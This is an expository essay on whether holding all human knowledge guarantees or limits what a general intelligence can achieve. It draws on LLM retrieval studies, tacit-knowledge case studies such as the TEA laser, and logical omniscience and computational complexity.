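# Whether holding vast knowledge limits or guarantees what a general intelligence can achieve

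## The question and four reasons why a task can fail

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all asked whether great knowledge guarantees great ability, and whether it can limit ability. A thought experiment combines their versions of the question. It supposes a fully informed agent, which holds every item of knowledge humans now have, including every published measurement, proof and repair manual. How well the agent reasons is left open. It might be slow, far cleverer than any person, or clever in some subjects and hopeless in others. The question is what such an agent could still fail to do, and why.

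Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, made the agent less imaginary because they store much of what they read in their numerical parameters. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) reprints a puzzle that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put to a scientist. Patel said these systems had memorized more or less the whole corpus of human knowledge, and he asked why they had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would spot a medical cure or two. He reported that nobody had given him a good answer. His premise exaggerates what the models held, and the models have changed a good deal since February 2025. But he posed the puzzle well, because he granted that the models had the knowledge and asked what else they lacked.

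### What the words mean

In this report, knowledge means information about the world, or about how to do things, that an agent holds and can in principle use. Philosophers since Plato have usually also required that the belief be true and justified. The looser definition suits machines better, and it also suits the whole body of human knowledge, some of which is surely false.

Reasoning is deriving information that the agent does not already hold in usable form, by combining or transforming what it does hold. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It describes retrieval as involving little or no transformation of the information, and reasoning as involving intermediate operations such as calculation or comparison. It treats the two as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need both. Recalling the capital of France is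 near the retrieval end, and multiplying two eight-digit numbers is near the reasoning end. Answering whether whales have lungs could involve mainly one or the other, since you may have been told that they do or inferred it from their being mammals.

General intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence similarly in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They added that intelligence requires coping with possibilities the agent could not wholly anticipate, not just dealing with a fully known environment. On their view, an agent that only met situations its knowledge already covered would have shown very little intelligence.

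*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) contains many similar definitions, but they differ in what they count. One counts only "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes physical strength, money and machinery. Another includes making the best use of limited resources, such as time. An agent that has worked out how to build a power station can't build one without steel, but under the first definition the lack of steel doesn't make it any less intelligent.

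Recent attempts to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) also separate knowledge from reasoning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists memory (storing and retrieving information), learning (acquiring new knowledge or skills) and reasoning (drawing valid conclusions) as separate faculties, and treats problem solving as a composite that uses several at once. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) makes finer divisions, with ten components each worth a tenth of the total score. Breadth of general knowledge is one component and fluent access to stored knowledge is another, so holding every fact would directly secure one tenth of the score.

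### Having a fact, retrieving it and using it

Access is scored separately because an LLM can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. For example, it may answer correctly that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLMs for this kind of lapse, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. To check whether it could retrieve the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction.

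GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% when they had to answer without first generating intermediate text, called thinking. Across the study, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, since success on either storage task counted as having the fact, while retrieval required success on all four questions. But scoring does not explain the whole gap, because on reverse questions the models did worse at producing the answer but no worse at picking it out of a list.

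A system can hold a fact and still fail to use it. Asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most frontier models answered "walk", though presumably they all knew that washing a car requires the car. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) starts from this example and tests 14 models on 100 scenarios with a similar hidden requirement, each paired with a version that lacks it. Seven models tended to give the answer that fit the requirement even when the requirement was absent, so some of their correct answers came more from habit than from inference.

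In two open-weight models, a simple classifier reading the internal state could tell with at least 88% accuracy whether the requirement applied. This is good evidence that the information was present, but weaker evidence about why the models didn't use it, because in one model, copying in the internal state from a prompt that spelled out the requirement hardly changed the answer.

A more direct way to separate having knowledge from using it is to give models the relevant facts. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions derived from Korean examinations and other tests. In the 209 hardest questions, two or more rules compete and the model must decide which one governs the case. Eight models given the relevant facts scored between 62.7% and 94.3% on these questions. Adding statements about how the rules relate to one another raised every model's score,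 by 2.9 to 15.3 points.

These numbers need careful interpretation because the researchers kept only questions that a weaker model had got wrong. The strongest model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 92.3% on the hard questions without help, about the same as on the easier ones. So the gap between holding a fact and using it depends on the system and can shrink.

For the fully informed agent, having is settled by stipulation. Retrieval and use are not.

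### Four reasons for failure

The agent can fail at a task for four reasons. The task may be physically impossible, whatever anyone knows. It may require information that nobody has. The agent may have the information but not have worked out what follows from it. Or it may know what to do but lack the time, materials or permission.

One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what the agent would need to succeed. If more thinking would be enough, without new observations, the agent has not drawn a consequence of what it already knows. If it needs a measurement that nobody has made, it lacks information. If it needs a workshop, a budget, a licence or another ten years, it lacks means. If nothing would help, the task is physically impossible.

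The closest precedent for this scheme is a list in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay lists five factors that limit intelligence or have to accompany it: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. Four of them map fairly easily onto the reasons above. The need for data corresponds to missing information, physical laws to impossibility, and both the slowness of the world and human constraints to shortages of means. Intrinsic complexity, Amodei's heading for chaotic and unpredictable systems, fits more than one category.

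His list omits the undrawn consequence, a conclusion that follows from what an agent knows but that it hasn't worked out. He leaves it out because he assumes a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which would have plenty of capacity for thinking. The fully informed agent has plenty of knowledge but may not be able to think enough to draw such conclusions.

Five tasks show how the reasons work, and how they overlap.

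| Task | Chief reason for failure | What else stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Building a perpetual-motion machine | Physically impossible | Nothing else matters |
| Predicting a long pinball run | Nobody has the information | Physics rules out measuring the ball finely enough |
| Finding a treatment implied by two unconnected papers | Nobody has worked out the consequence | Showing that it works takes patients and new data |
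| Learning a new drug's side effects | Nobody has the information | Trials take years and need permission |
| Building a fusion power plant by next month | Lack of time, materials and permission | Some of the engineering knowledge does not exist |

Building a perpetual-motion machine is the clearest example of a physically impossible task, because a device that does work forever with no supply of energy violates the conservation of energy. The agent's knowledge would only help it avoid a futile attempt. *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible*, an answer page from the site AISafety.info, notes that extensive observations also supported Newtonian gravity until physicists found conditions where it failed. An agent that has only human knowledge can therefore judge a task impossible only according to the best current theory, although a judgment based on energy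 conservation is about as safe as any of this kind.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that knowing a pinball's launch to atom-scale precision allows useful prediction for about twelve bounces. A longer forecast fails for two reasons that are hard to separate. Nobody has the finer information it would need, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from getting it.

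With the two papers, "finding" could mean noticing that one result bears on the other, or establishing that the treatment cures anybody. Noticing the connection takes only thought, and an agent that holds both papers has everything it needs. Establishing the cure takes information the agent doesn't have, so once the hypothesis is stated, the obstacle changes from an undrawn consequence to missing information.

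The agent lacks information about the new drug's side effects, but it could guess at some of them from similar molecules. In principle the effects follow from the chemistry of the drug and the state of each patient's body, but nobody has recorded those states in nearly enough detail. The calculation might also be intractable, meaning solvable in principle but only with more steps than any available resources allow. So the boundary between information nobody has and information nobody has worked out depends partly on how much the agent can compute. Waiving the paperwork for drug trials would not remove the delay. Amodei thinks that trial rules add unnecessary time, but he also notes that experiments on people often take years, and studies of long-term outcomes decades.

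The fusion task fails mainly because of its deadline. Stars run on fusion, so physics allows it, and a plant that nobody could finish by next month might be feasible in thirty years. Amodei argues more generally that constraints that are strict in the short run often loosen later, as when researchers find a laboratory method that replaces a slow experiment on live animals.

Permission differs from the other means, such as steel, because its absence doesn't stop every agent. A missing licence stops only an agent that respects the law or one that other people can restrain.

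In general, a task succeeds only when all four obstacles are absent. Removing the main one often reveals another, so lack of knowledge is rarely the only reason a task fails.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about the limits of very capable agents tend to blend three claims that need separate evidence: that knowledge is not sufficient for achievement, that physics limits every agent, and that too much stored knowledge can hurt.

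Chess illustrates the claim about sufficiency. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of advanced AI, contrasts it with tic-tac-toe, where almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. The rules of chess fit on a page and both players see the whole board, yet machines have beaten the best humans since 1997 without having any facts about the position that their opponents lacked. Outside games, *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* describes an agent's power as depending on the technologies it invents and the resources it controls, as well as its cognitive capabilities.

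The claim that physics limits every agent is a different kind of claim, because those limits apply no matter how much an agent knows. The existence of a limit also doesn't show that any agent is near it. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses chaotic systems to question the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *superintelligence is not omniscience*, objects that the post merges two propositions, that superintelligence can fall short of omniscience and that it can still have ample headroom above humans. The commenter accepts both. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes a stronger objection. It argues that the same logic would apply to humans, yet people manage to carry out plans in a chaotic world. This seems correct as a reply to the sweeping version of the argument, but it doesn't address the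 narrower point that some tasks, such as long pinball forecasts, have a low ceiling for everyone.

So an agent can be subject to both of these claims and still be very powerful. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that any heat engine such an agent builds will obey the Carnot limit on efficiency, but humans built an industrial economy under the same limit. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* gives a rough estimate of speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If a thousand transistor operations did the work of one neural spike, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. This estimate covers the speed of thought, not its quality, but it suggests how much room the laws of physics leave.

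Of the three claims, only the claim that stored knowledge can hurt implies that knowing more could leave an agent worse off. *BrainBench* (2026) attributes errors like the car-wash answer to a pattern learned from millions of examples, that people walk to nearby places, which overrides a fact the model has also stored. Such failures alone can't show whether the cause is the amount of knowledge or only poor selection from it. To find out, researchers would have to compare agents that reason equally well but differ in how much knowledge they have stored.

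## What can be gathered as human knowledge and what is left out

"All human knowledge" can mean everything people have written down or everything that anyone knows. An agent that had read every book, paper and patent would still lack what people keep secret, what nobody recorded, and what people can do but can't describe. The fully informed agent has all of these by definition. A language model has only what was in its training data, so if it fails because it lacks some unwritten skill, the fully informed agent wouldn't necessarily fail too.

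Secrecy and loss are the simplest ways for knowledge to go missing. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran a new kind of laser early in 1968 and kept it classified for two years, so during 1969 some people knew how to build the device but no public library held the design. But if a recipe died with the last cook who used it, humans no longer have it, and even the fully informed agent would have to rediscover it.

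Other knowledge is hard to gather because it is scattered among many people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules, is only part of what a society knows. Another part is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shopkeeper knows which customers pay late, and a caretaker knows which boiler is unreliable. Hayek thought that such knowledge gives practically everyone some advantage over everyone else, and that society can use it only if the person who has it makes the relevant decisions or actively cooperates in them.

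His argument is a problem for anyone trying to assemble a fully informed agent, but less of a problem for the finished agent, which would know about both the late payers and the boiler. This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly, though, so the agent would need a constant supply of new reports. A list of late payers may be useless after a year, while a physics textbook is still nearly all true. Phones and sensors now provide many reports that in 1945 only a person on the spot could have given.

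### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) discusses knowledge that people have but can't state. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even be wrong about how she does it. People also recognise faces without being able to say how. Polanyi describes a British police file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness of a suspect, though the picture was still only one clue among others. He also cites an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which preceded an electric shock. They came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when the experimenters asked which they were.

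Such examples show that a person can know something she can't put into words, but not that nobody could, since the experimenters knew which syllables came before a shock. Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which can help in training. But he thinks such studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every fragment must still find the knack of combining them. Instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to work out what they leave out. On this view, an agent could have an excellent description of cycling and still need to learn part of the skill by riding.

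### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as swim. Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) that the second can't be reduced to the first. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or doesn't see how to apply it.

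Perhaps he only lacks some further facts, about when to use each maxim. Ryle used a regress argument to block this suggestion:

1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering, intelligently, a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering propositions is itself something people do well or badly. The chess player might consider the wrong maxim.
3. So considering the right maxim requires first considering another proposition, about which maxims to consider.
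4. The same goes for that act of considering, and for the one before it, so nobody could ever begin.

Ryle compared the situation to a world in which everyone has to borrow money but nobody has any to lend.

Critics usually reject the first step of Ryle's regress argument because people often act on what they know without considering it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without thinking of the proposition that this opens the door. If people can use a fact this automatically, the regress never starts. Ryle's defenders answer that even an unintended use of knowledge can be intelligent or stupid, as when a driver remembers to check the blind spot, and they try to rebuild the regress on that basis.

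Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, defend the opposite view, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Roughly, you know how to swim if you know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. But a beginner can learn this at the poolside, from an instructor who points at a swimmer and correctly tells her that she could swim like that too, and she may still sink. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that she must grasp the fact in a practical way (under a "practical mode of presentation"), not just by watching.

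Critics find this addition obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the machine can already execute. On her account, grasping a task practically means representing it as instructions of that kind.

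Ryle, Stanley and Williamson can all accept that an agent that has read everything might recite every maxim of surgery and still be unable to operate. Ryle would say it could have every fact and still lack the skill, while Stanley and Williamson would say its knowledge of the facts is deficient, because reading a fact isn't the same as grasping it practically. A fully informed agent, whose knowledge includes how to do things, has the surgeon's know-how on either view. But if Pavese is right, a surgeon's instructions end in movements of a surgeon's hands, so an agent with different hands, or none, would have to work out its own instructions.

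Ryle's argument is strongest when the skill is reasoning itself. He describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further premise, that if these premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and no number of added premises will help. However many rules an agent stores, some part of it must be able to apply a rule without looking up another one. A computer's hardware does this, so the requirement is easy to meet, but storing more facts doesn't meet it.

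### What the laser papers left out

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how this kind of know-how travels between laboratories. The Canadian laser that stayed secret until 1970 was the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed members of all seven, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

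None of the scientists interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was considerable. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and some scientists thought they would have misled a builder. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one, and many had to do so several times. People tried twice to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

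Contact gave them some ordinary information that rivals held back. One scientist told Collins that he always told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without the important part. Other details went unmentioned because nobody knew they mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then considered insignificant, and a Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his previous experience. Another group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't make it run, and gave up without learning why.

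Collins chose this case to illustrate a thesis, and he thought a new experimental field was unusually suitable for that. Evidence from seven laboratories can't establish how often papers are insufficient in science generally, or that written instructions could never be enough. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. One American university was trying to follow it, although the university began by telephoning the authors.

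A second case helps separate the causes. For about twenty years, a Moscow group had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly, with a "quality factor" of up to 400 million. Nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a Glasgow group exchanged visits with the Russians and finally passed 100 million in June 1999, with a Russian colleague working beside them. The Glasgow group said they had mainly learned patience, because he would vary the set-up for days before believing a disappointing reading. Collins points out that papers could include some of this by stating how many attempts a result took and how often attempts still fail. Personal contact also wasn't strictly necessary, since an Australian group reported repeating the result independently a month later.

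Collins applied a new list of five kinds of tacit knowledge to this case. He found no sign that the fifth kind had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups already shared a broad language of science. The last column below lists what might supply each kind.

| Kind | Why a reader doesn't get it | What might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Publication |
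| Mismatched salience | The holder doesn't realise that the reader needs it | Watching the work, or a fuller record |
| Ostensive | Pointing conveys it, but words, diagrams and photographs don't | Demonstration, perhaps on video |
| Unrecognised | The holder does it without realising that it matters | Imitation, or better science |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how, as in speaking their native language | Long practice among people who can do it |

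An agent that knew everything each scientist knew would lose nothing to concealment or mismatched salience. Unrecognised knowledge could still be lost, because the agent would have the right habit without knowing that it was important, and might drop it when circumstances changed. In his 2010 book, Collins went further and argued that one important form of tacit knowledge is located in society and not in any individual, according to a review by Taber (2013). If that is right, even pooling what every individual knows might leave something out.

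### Video, sensors and practice

Machines can now learn from video, sensor records and practice in simulation as well as text, and these might capture much of what text omits. An example in Polanyi's article hints at this. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice but recognised him in a film of him walking about. A camera also records details that nobody thought to write down. The Russians hung their sapphire on a very short support, and the Glasgow group appreciated this only by watching. A published diagram had shown the short support, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic, whereas film would have been harder to misread.

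Simulation lets the learner make its own mistakes, which partly answers Polanyi's point that instruction relies on the pupil's own effort. But a simulator contains only what its makers put into it. If they don't know that a transformer's inductance matters, practice won't reveal it unless they have modelled the physics in enough detail for the effect to appear by itself.

A randomized trial provides some evidence about how far beginners can get without a teacher. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could help novices acquire skills with both beneficial and dangerous uses. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a real biology laboratory without a human instructor. They assigned 76 people to use the internet without LLMs, and 77 to use the internet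 plus the leading LLMs of summer 2025.

Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

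The main comparison is weak because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Partial progress looked better for LLM users, who were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Conclusions about tacit skill are even harder to draw. A trial would need to compare people who had a mentor with people who had only text, and nobody in this one had a mentor. Some of the LLMs' failures were also factual errors, such as recommending the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits the idea that demonstration conveys things that text doesn't. But both groups did much better than expected at cell culture, which the researchers had thought would be difficult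 because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. At least some supposedly tacit skill could be learned from videos, searching and repeated attempts.

Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not be a good estimate of what the most capable systems could do, and they note that newer specialised models make fewer errors. The trial also tested only how much novices gained from consulting a model, so it doesn't show what a system could do with instruments it controlled itself.

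### Mistakes in the record

The fully informed agent would also inherit people's mistakes. The inventors of the TEA laser went ahead despite written and spoken assurances that its principle could not work. An agent with all human knowledge in 1967 would have had those assurances, and if it had trusted them, it would have classed the laser as an impossible task. Even after the laser worked, one of its developers told Collins that he had four mutually contradictory theories of how the improved version operated. A source laboratory also gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. One group found this machining impossibly difficult, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

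How easily the agent could correct an error would depend on what else it held. The Glasgow group once spent three weeks failing to get a high reading from a piece of Russian sapphire. When they wrote to their Russian colleague, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece had never been as good as he had told them. An agent that held both his statement and the notebooks could have caught the mistake, provided that it thought to compare them and knew which to trust. Comparing the four theories of the laser would show that they can't all be right, but choosing between them might take an experiment. Until somebody tried a rougher electrode, there may have been no evidence against the belief that electrodes needed precise machining, so the agent would probably have shared it.

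## Representing knowledge and working out what follows from it

Suppose an agent holds both the Russian scientist's statement and the Moscow notebooks but has not yet compared them. Whether it already knows of the mistake depends on what counts as knowing. In *The Knowledge Level* (1981), Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, defined knowledge by what it does for an agent rather than by how the agent stores it.

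He began with a principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent to work out its behaviour from this principle. Suppose a man who wants coffee walks past the machine on his floor and takes the stairs to the next. An observer can explain this by supposing he knows the nearer machine is broken, without knowing anything about his brain.

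Newell argued that knowledge is not the same as a stored structure. A chess position is finite, but endless facts about it could matter to a player who wants to win, such as whether the queen can take a pawn now, or next move, or if the bishop moves. The player generates these facts when she needs them instead of storing them, so a list of what is in her memory would leave out most of what she knows.

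On this definition, knowledge that an agent doesn't use hardly counts as knowledge. If knowledge is instead whatever an agent has stored, the models that advised walking to the car wash presumably knew that the car had to be there. But an observer who ascribed that knowledge to them, along with the goal of giving good advice, would have wrongly predicted that they would advise driving. Newell did allow for knowledge that is slow to reach. When programmers say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, he took them to mean that no amount of processing would produce the right move. If enough processing would produce it, the program has the knowledge, even if extracting it takes too long to be useful.

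So part of the dispute about whether knowledge guarantees ability is about how to define knowledge. On Newell's definition, an agent with great knowledge chooses well almost automatically, because observers would ascribe less knowledge to it if it chose badly. If knowledge instead means what the agent has stored, how well it chooses is an open question that experiments can help to answer. The fully informed agent has knowledge in this second sense.

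Newell's principle doesn't always specify what an agent will do, because knowledge doesn't settle a conflict between goals. His example is Frank Stockton's story of a princess whose lover must open one of two doors. She knows which door hides a tiger and which hides her rival in beauty, whom he would have to marry, and he will open whichever one she indicates. She has all the relevant facts, but they don't determine which door she will choose.

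### Logical omniscience

If an agent knows whatever it could extract with enough processing, it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Newell accepted this. Standard logics of knowledge reach the same conclusion by a different route:

1. Represent an agent's knowledge as a set of possible worlds, meaning all the complete ways things could be that fit what it knows.
2. The agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every one of these worlds.
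3. If a conclusion follows from things the agent knows, then it is true in every world where those things are true.
4. So the conclusion is true in all of the agent's worlds, and the agent knows it.

Such an agent is logically omniscient. It also knows every tautology, as Halpern and Pucella note in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, because a tautology is true in all possible worlds.

No finite reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. You can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and they determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses this difficulty and credits the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka with naming it the problem of logical omniscience. The problem is to find a formal account of knowledge that allows people to learn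 new things "without leaving their armchairs". Aaronson also cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that a logically omniscient person would gain nothing from the main activity of philosophy, which is contemplating facts she already knew.

If a fully informed agent were logically omniscient, it would know everything that follows from its information. It would know the best move in every chess position, every theorem that follows from current axioms, and every treatment implied by papers that nobody has read together. It would fail at a task only if the task was physically impossible or if it lacked the necessary information or means. People who expect an agent with all human knowledge to make many discoveries may be assuming logical omniscience without noticing.

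Newell's defence was that the knowledge level is an approximation, and often a poor one. It correctly predicts that someone can find the bedroom in his own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers. It fails to predict what someone will work out after only a short time studying a new set of mathematical axioms, because that also depends on how he searches for conclusions.

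Logicians have tried to repair the theory itself, and Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches. The first lists the sentences an agent knows and doesn't require the list to include their consequences. The second adds awareness, so that an agent explicitly knows a consequence only if it has the relevant ideas in mind. The third counts an agent as knowing whatever its algorithm can compute. The fourth adds impossible worlds, in which logic fails, so that an agent can consider it possible that a theorem is false.

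### Knowing as having a fast method

Aaronson objects that listing sentences doesn't explain how or why an agent knows them. He thinks an account of knowing needs computational complexity, the study of how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In an example he takes from Stalnaker, most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1591, for instance by noticing that (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but far fewer could quickly find the prime factors of 1591. Both answers have the same content, so if knowledge is just a set of true statements, it is hard to explain how someone could know one and not the other.

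Aaronson argues that people in such cases know a method. To know Spanish or the rules of bridge, he says, is to have an internal algorithm that can answer a large and perhaps unlimited set of questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast algorithm for multiplying, but as far as anyone knows, neither people nor ordinary computers have one for factoring large numbers. There might be no such algorithm, in which case people's inability to factor a huge number isn't due to ignorance of one. Like Ryle, Aaronson treats knowing how to do something as more basic than knowing that something is true, though Aaronson's examples are questions with factual answers.

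An agent that can keep combining the fast methods it knows need not be omniscient, as a set of axioms that Alan Cobham published in 1965 shows. Roughly, the axioms count addition and multiplication as efficient, allow an agent to feed the output of one efficient procedure into another, and allow a limited amount of repetition. An agent that knew how to do everything these axioms imply could compute exactly the functions that take polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Perfect play on ever larger chessboards provably takes more than polynomial time, so it would be beyond such an agent.

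Aaronson doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and he raises objections to his own account. One is that a question can belong to many families, some harder than others. Whether 432,150 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) is an instance of a question about large numbers that people find hard, but also of a very easy question about large numbers ending in 0, so a person who notices the zero will know the answer. Another is that complexity theory describes how difficulty grows, which doesn't strictly imply anything about a single case. Perfect play on an ordinary board, for example, would take a fixed number of steps, something like 10^60. Aaronson still thinks that growth is usually a good guide to what is feasible.

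Despite these objections, the account describes the fully informed agent fairly well. The agent knows every algorithm that humans have found, so it has fast methods for an enormous range of questions but none for many others. It still has to recognise which method suits a question, and Ryle's chess pupil could fail to do that even if he had memorised every maxim.

### Problems with no method and problems that take too long

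For some families of questions, no method exists at all, fast or slow. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. A modern version of the proof supposes that somebody has written a checker that answers this correctly for every program:

1. Use the checker to build another program, called Contrary. When you give Contrary the text of a program, it uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
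2. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so nobody can have written it.

Problems of this kind are undecidable. An agent that works by computation couldn't solve them no matter how much it knew, and the obstacle is logical rather than physical. But the proof rules out only a single method that works for every program. The agent could easily tell that many particular programs stop, and it might settle a difficult one by finding a new argument.

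A problem is intractable if a method for solving it exists but takes too long. For example, a manager might have to decide which of 300 nurses will work on a holiday, under rules such as "at least one of Ann, Bob and Carol must work" and "Dev, Ewa and Finn can't all work". Each nurse either works or doesn't, so there are 2^300 possible rotas, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that checked a billion billion rotas every second would need more than 10^64 years to try them all. The manager already has all the information she needs, because her rules determine which rotas are acceptable.

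She might not need to try them all. No known method is fast for every set of such rules, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it. The rota problem is one of thousands that are "NP-complete", which means a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all the others.

These results describe the worst case, and many real instances are much easier. Programs that check the designs of computer chips routinely solve problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, because real constraints tend to have a structure that lets the program rule out many possibilities at once. The manager could also accept a rota that breaks one minor rule. So an agent probably can't work out some consequences of what it knows, but these results don't show that the most useful ones are out of reach. For example, the number of ways to pair up published papers is tiny compared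 with the number of rotas.

### How the form of knowledge changes the cost of inference

Newell summarized the relation between knowledge and its storage in the slogan "Representation = Knowledge + Access". Access requires computation, so each way of representing a body of knowledge makes some parts of it easy to reach and others hard.

Newell gives the example of a chessboard with two opposite corner squares removed, and asks whether dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares can cover the remaining 62. Representing the problem as all the ways to lay down dominoes leads to a hopeless search, but counting colours makes the answer easy. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. Newell reported that, at the time, nobody had found a reasonable way to get an AI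 system to look for the better representation.

Aaronson describes a similar case. A person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons don't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each, because she represents the problem by two numbers. But if you write the problem as a long formula of yes-or-no variables, standard search programs of the time would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of algorithms can't do better on such formulas.

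The language an agent uses to state its knowledge also matters. In the mid-1980s, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman argued that the more a formal language can express, the harder it generally is to work out what follows from statements in it.

In the rota example, suppose the manager's language only allows rules about two nurses at a time, such as "Ann or Bob must work". Each rule works as an if-then statement, such as "if Ann is off, Bob must work". A computer can follow these chains of consequences and quickly find an acceptable rota, or show that there isn't one, even though there are still 2^300 possible rotas. If the language also allows rules about three nurses, the computer may only be able to conclude from Ann being off that Bob or Carol must work. It then has to try one and perhaps come back later to try the other, and no known method avoids this kind of search in every case. But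 the two-nurse language can't express some of the rules the manager needs.

Brachman and Levesque found the same effect in a language for describing classes of things. Checking whether one description covers another was fast until they added a single construction, which made the problem intractable. No single form is likely to be both rich enough to state everything and fast to reason with, so an agent with all human knowledge could keep it in several forms and use whichever suits the question.

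### Facts in the parameters of a language model

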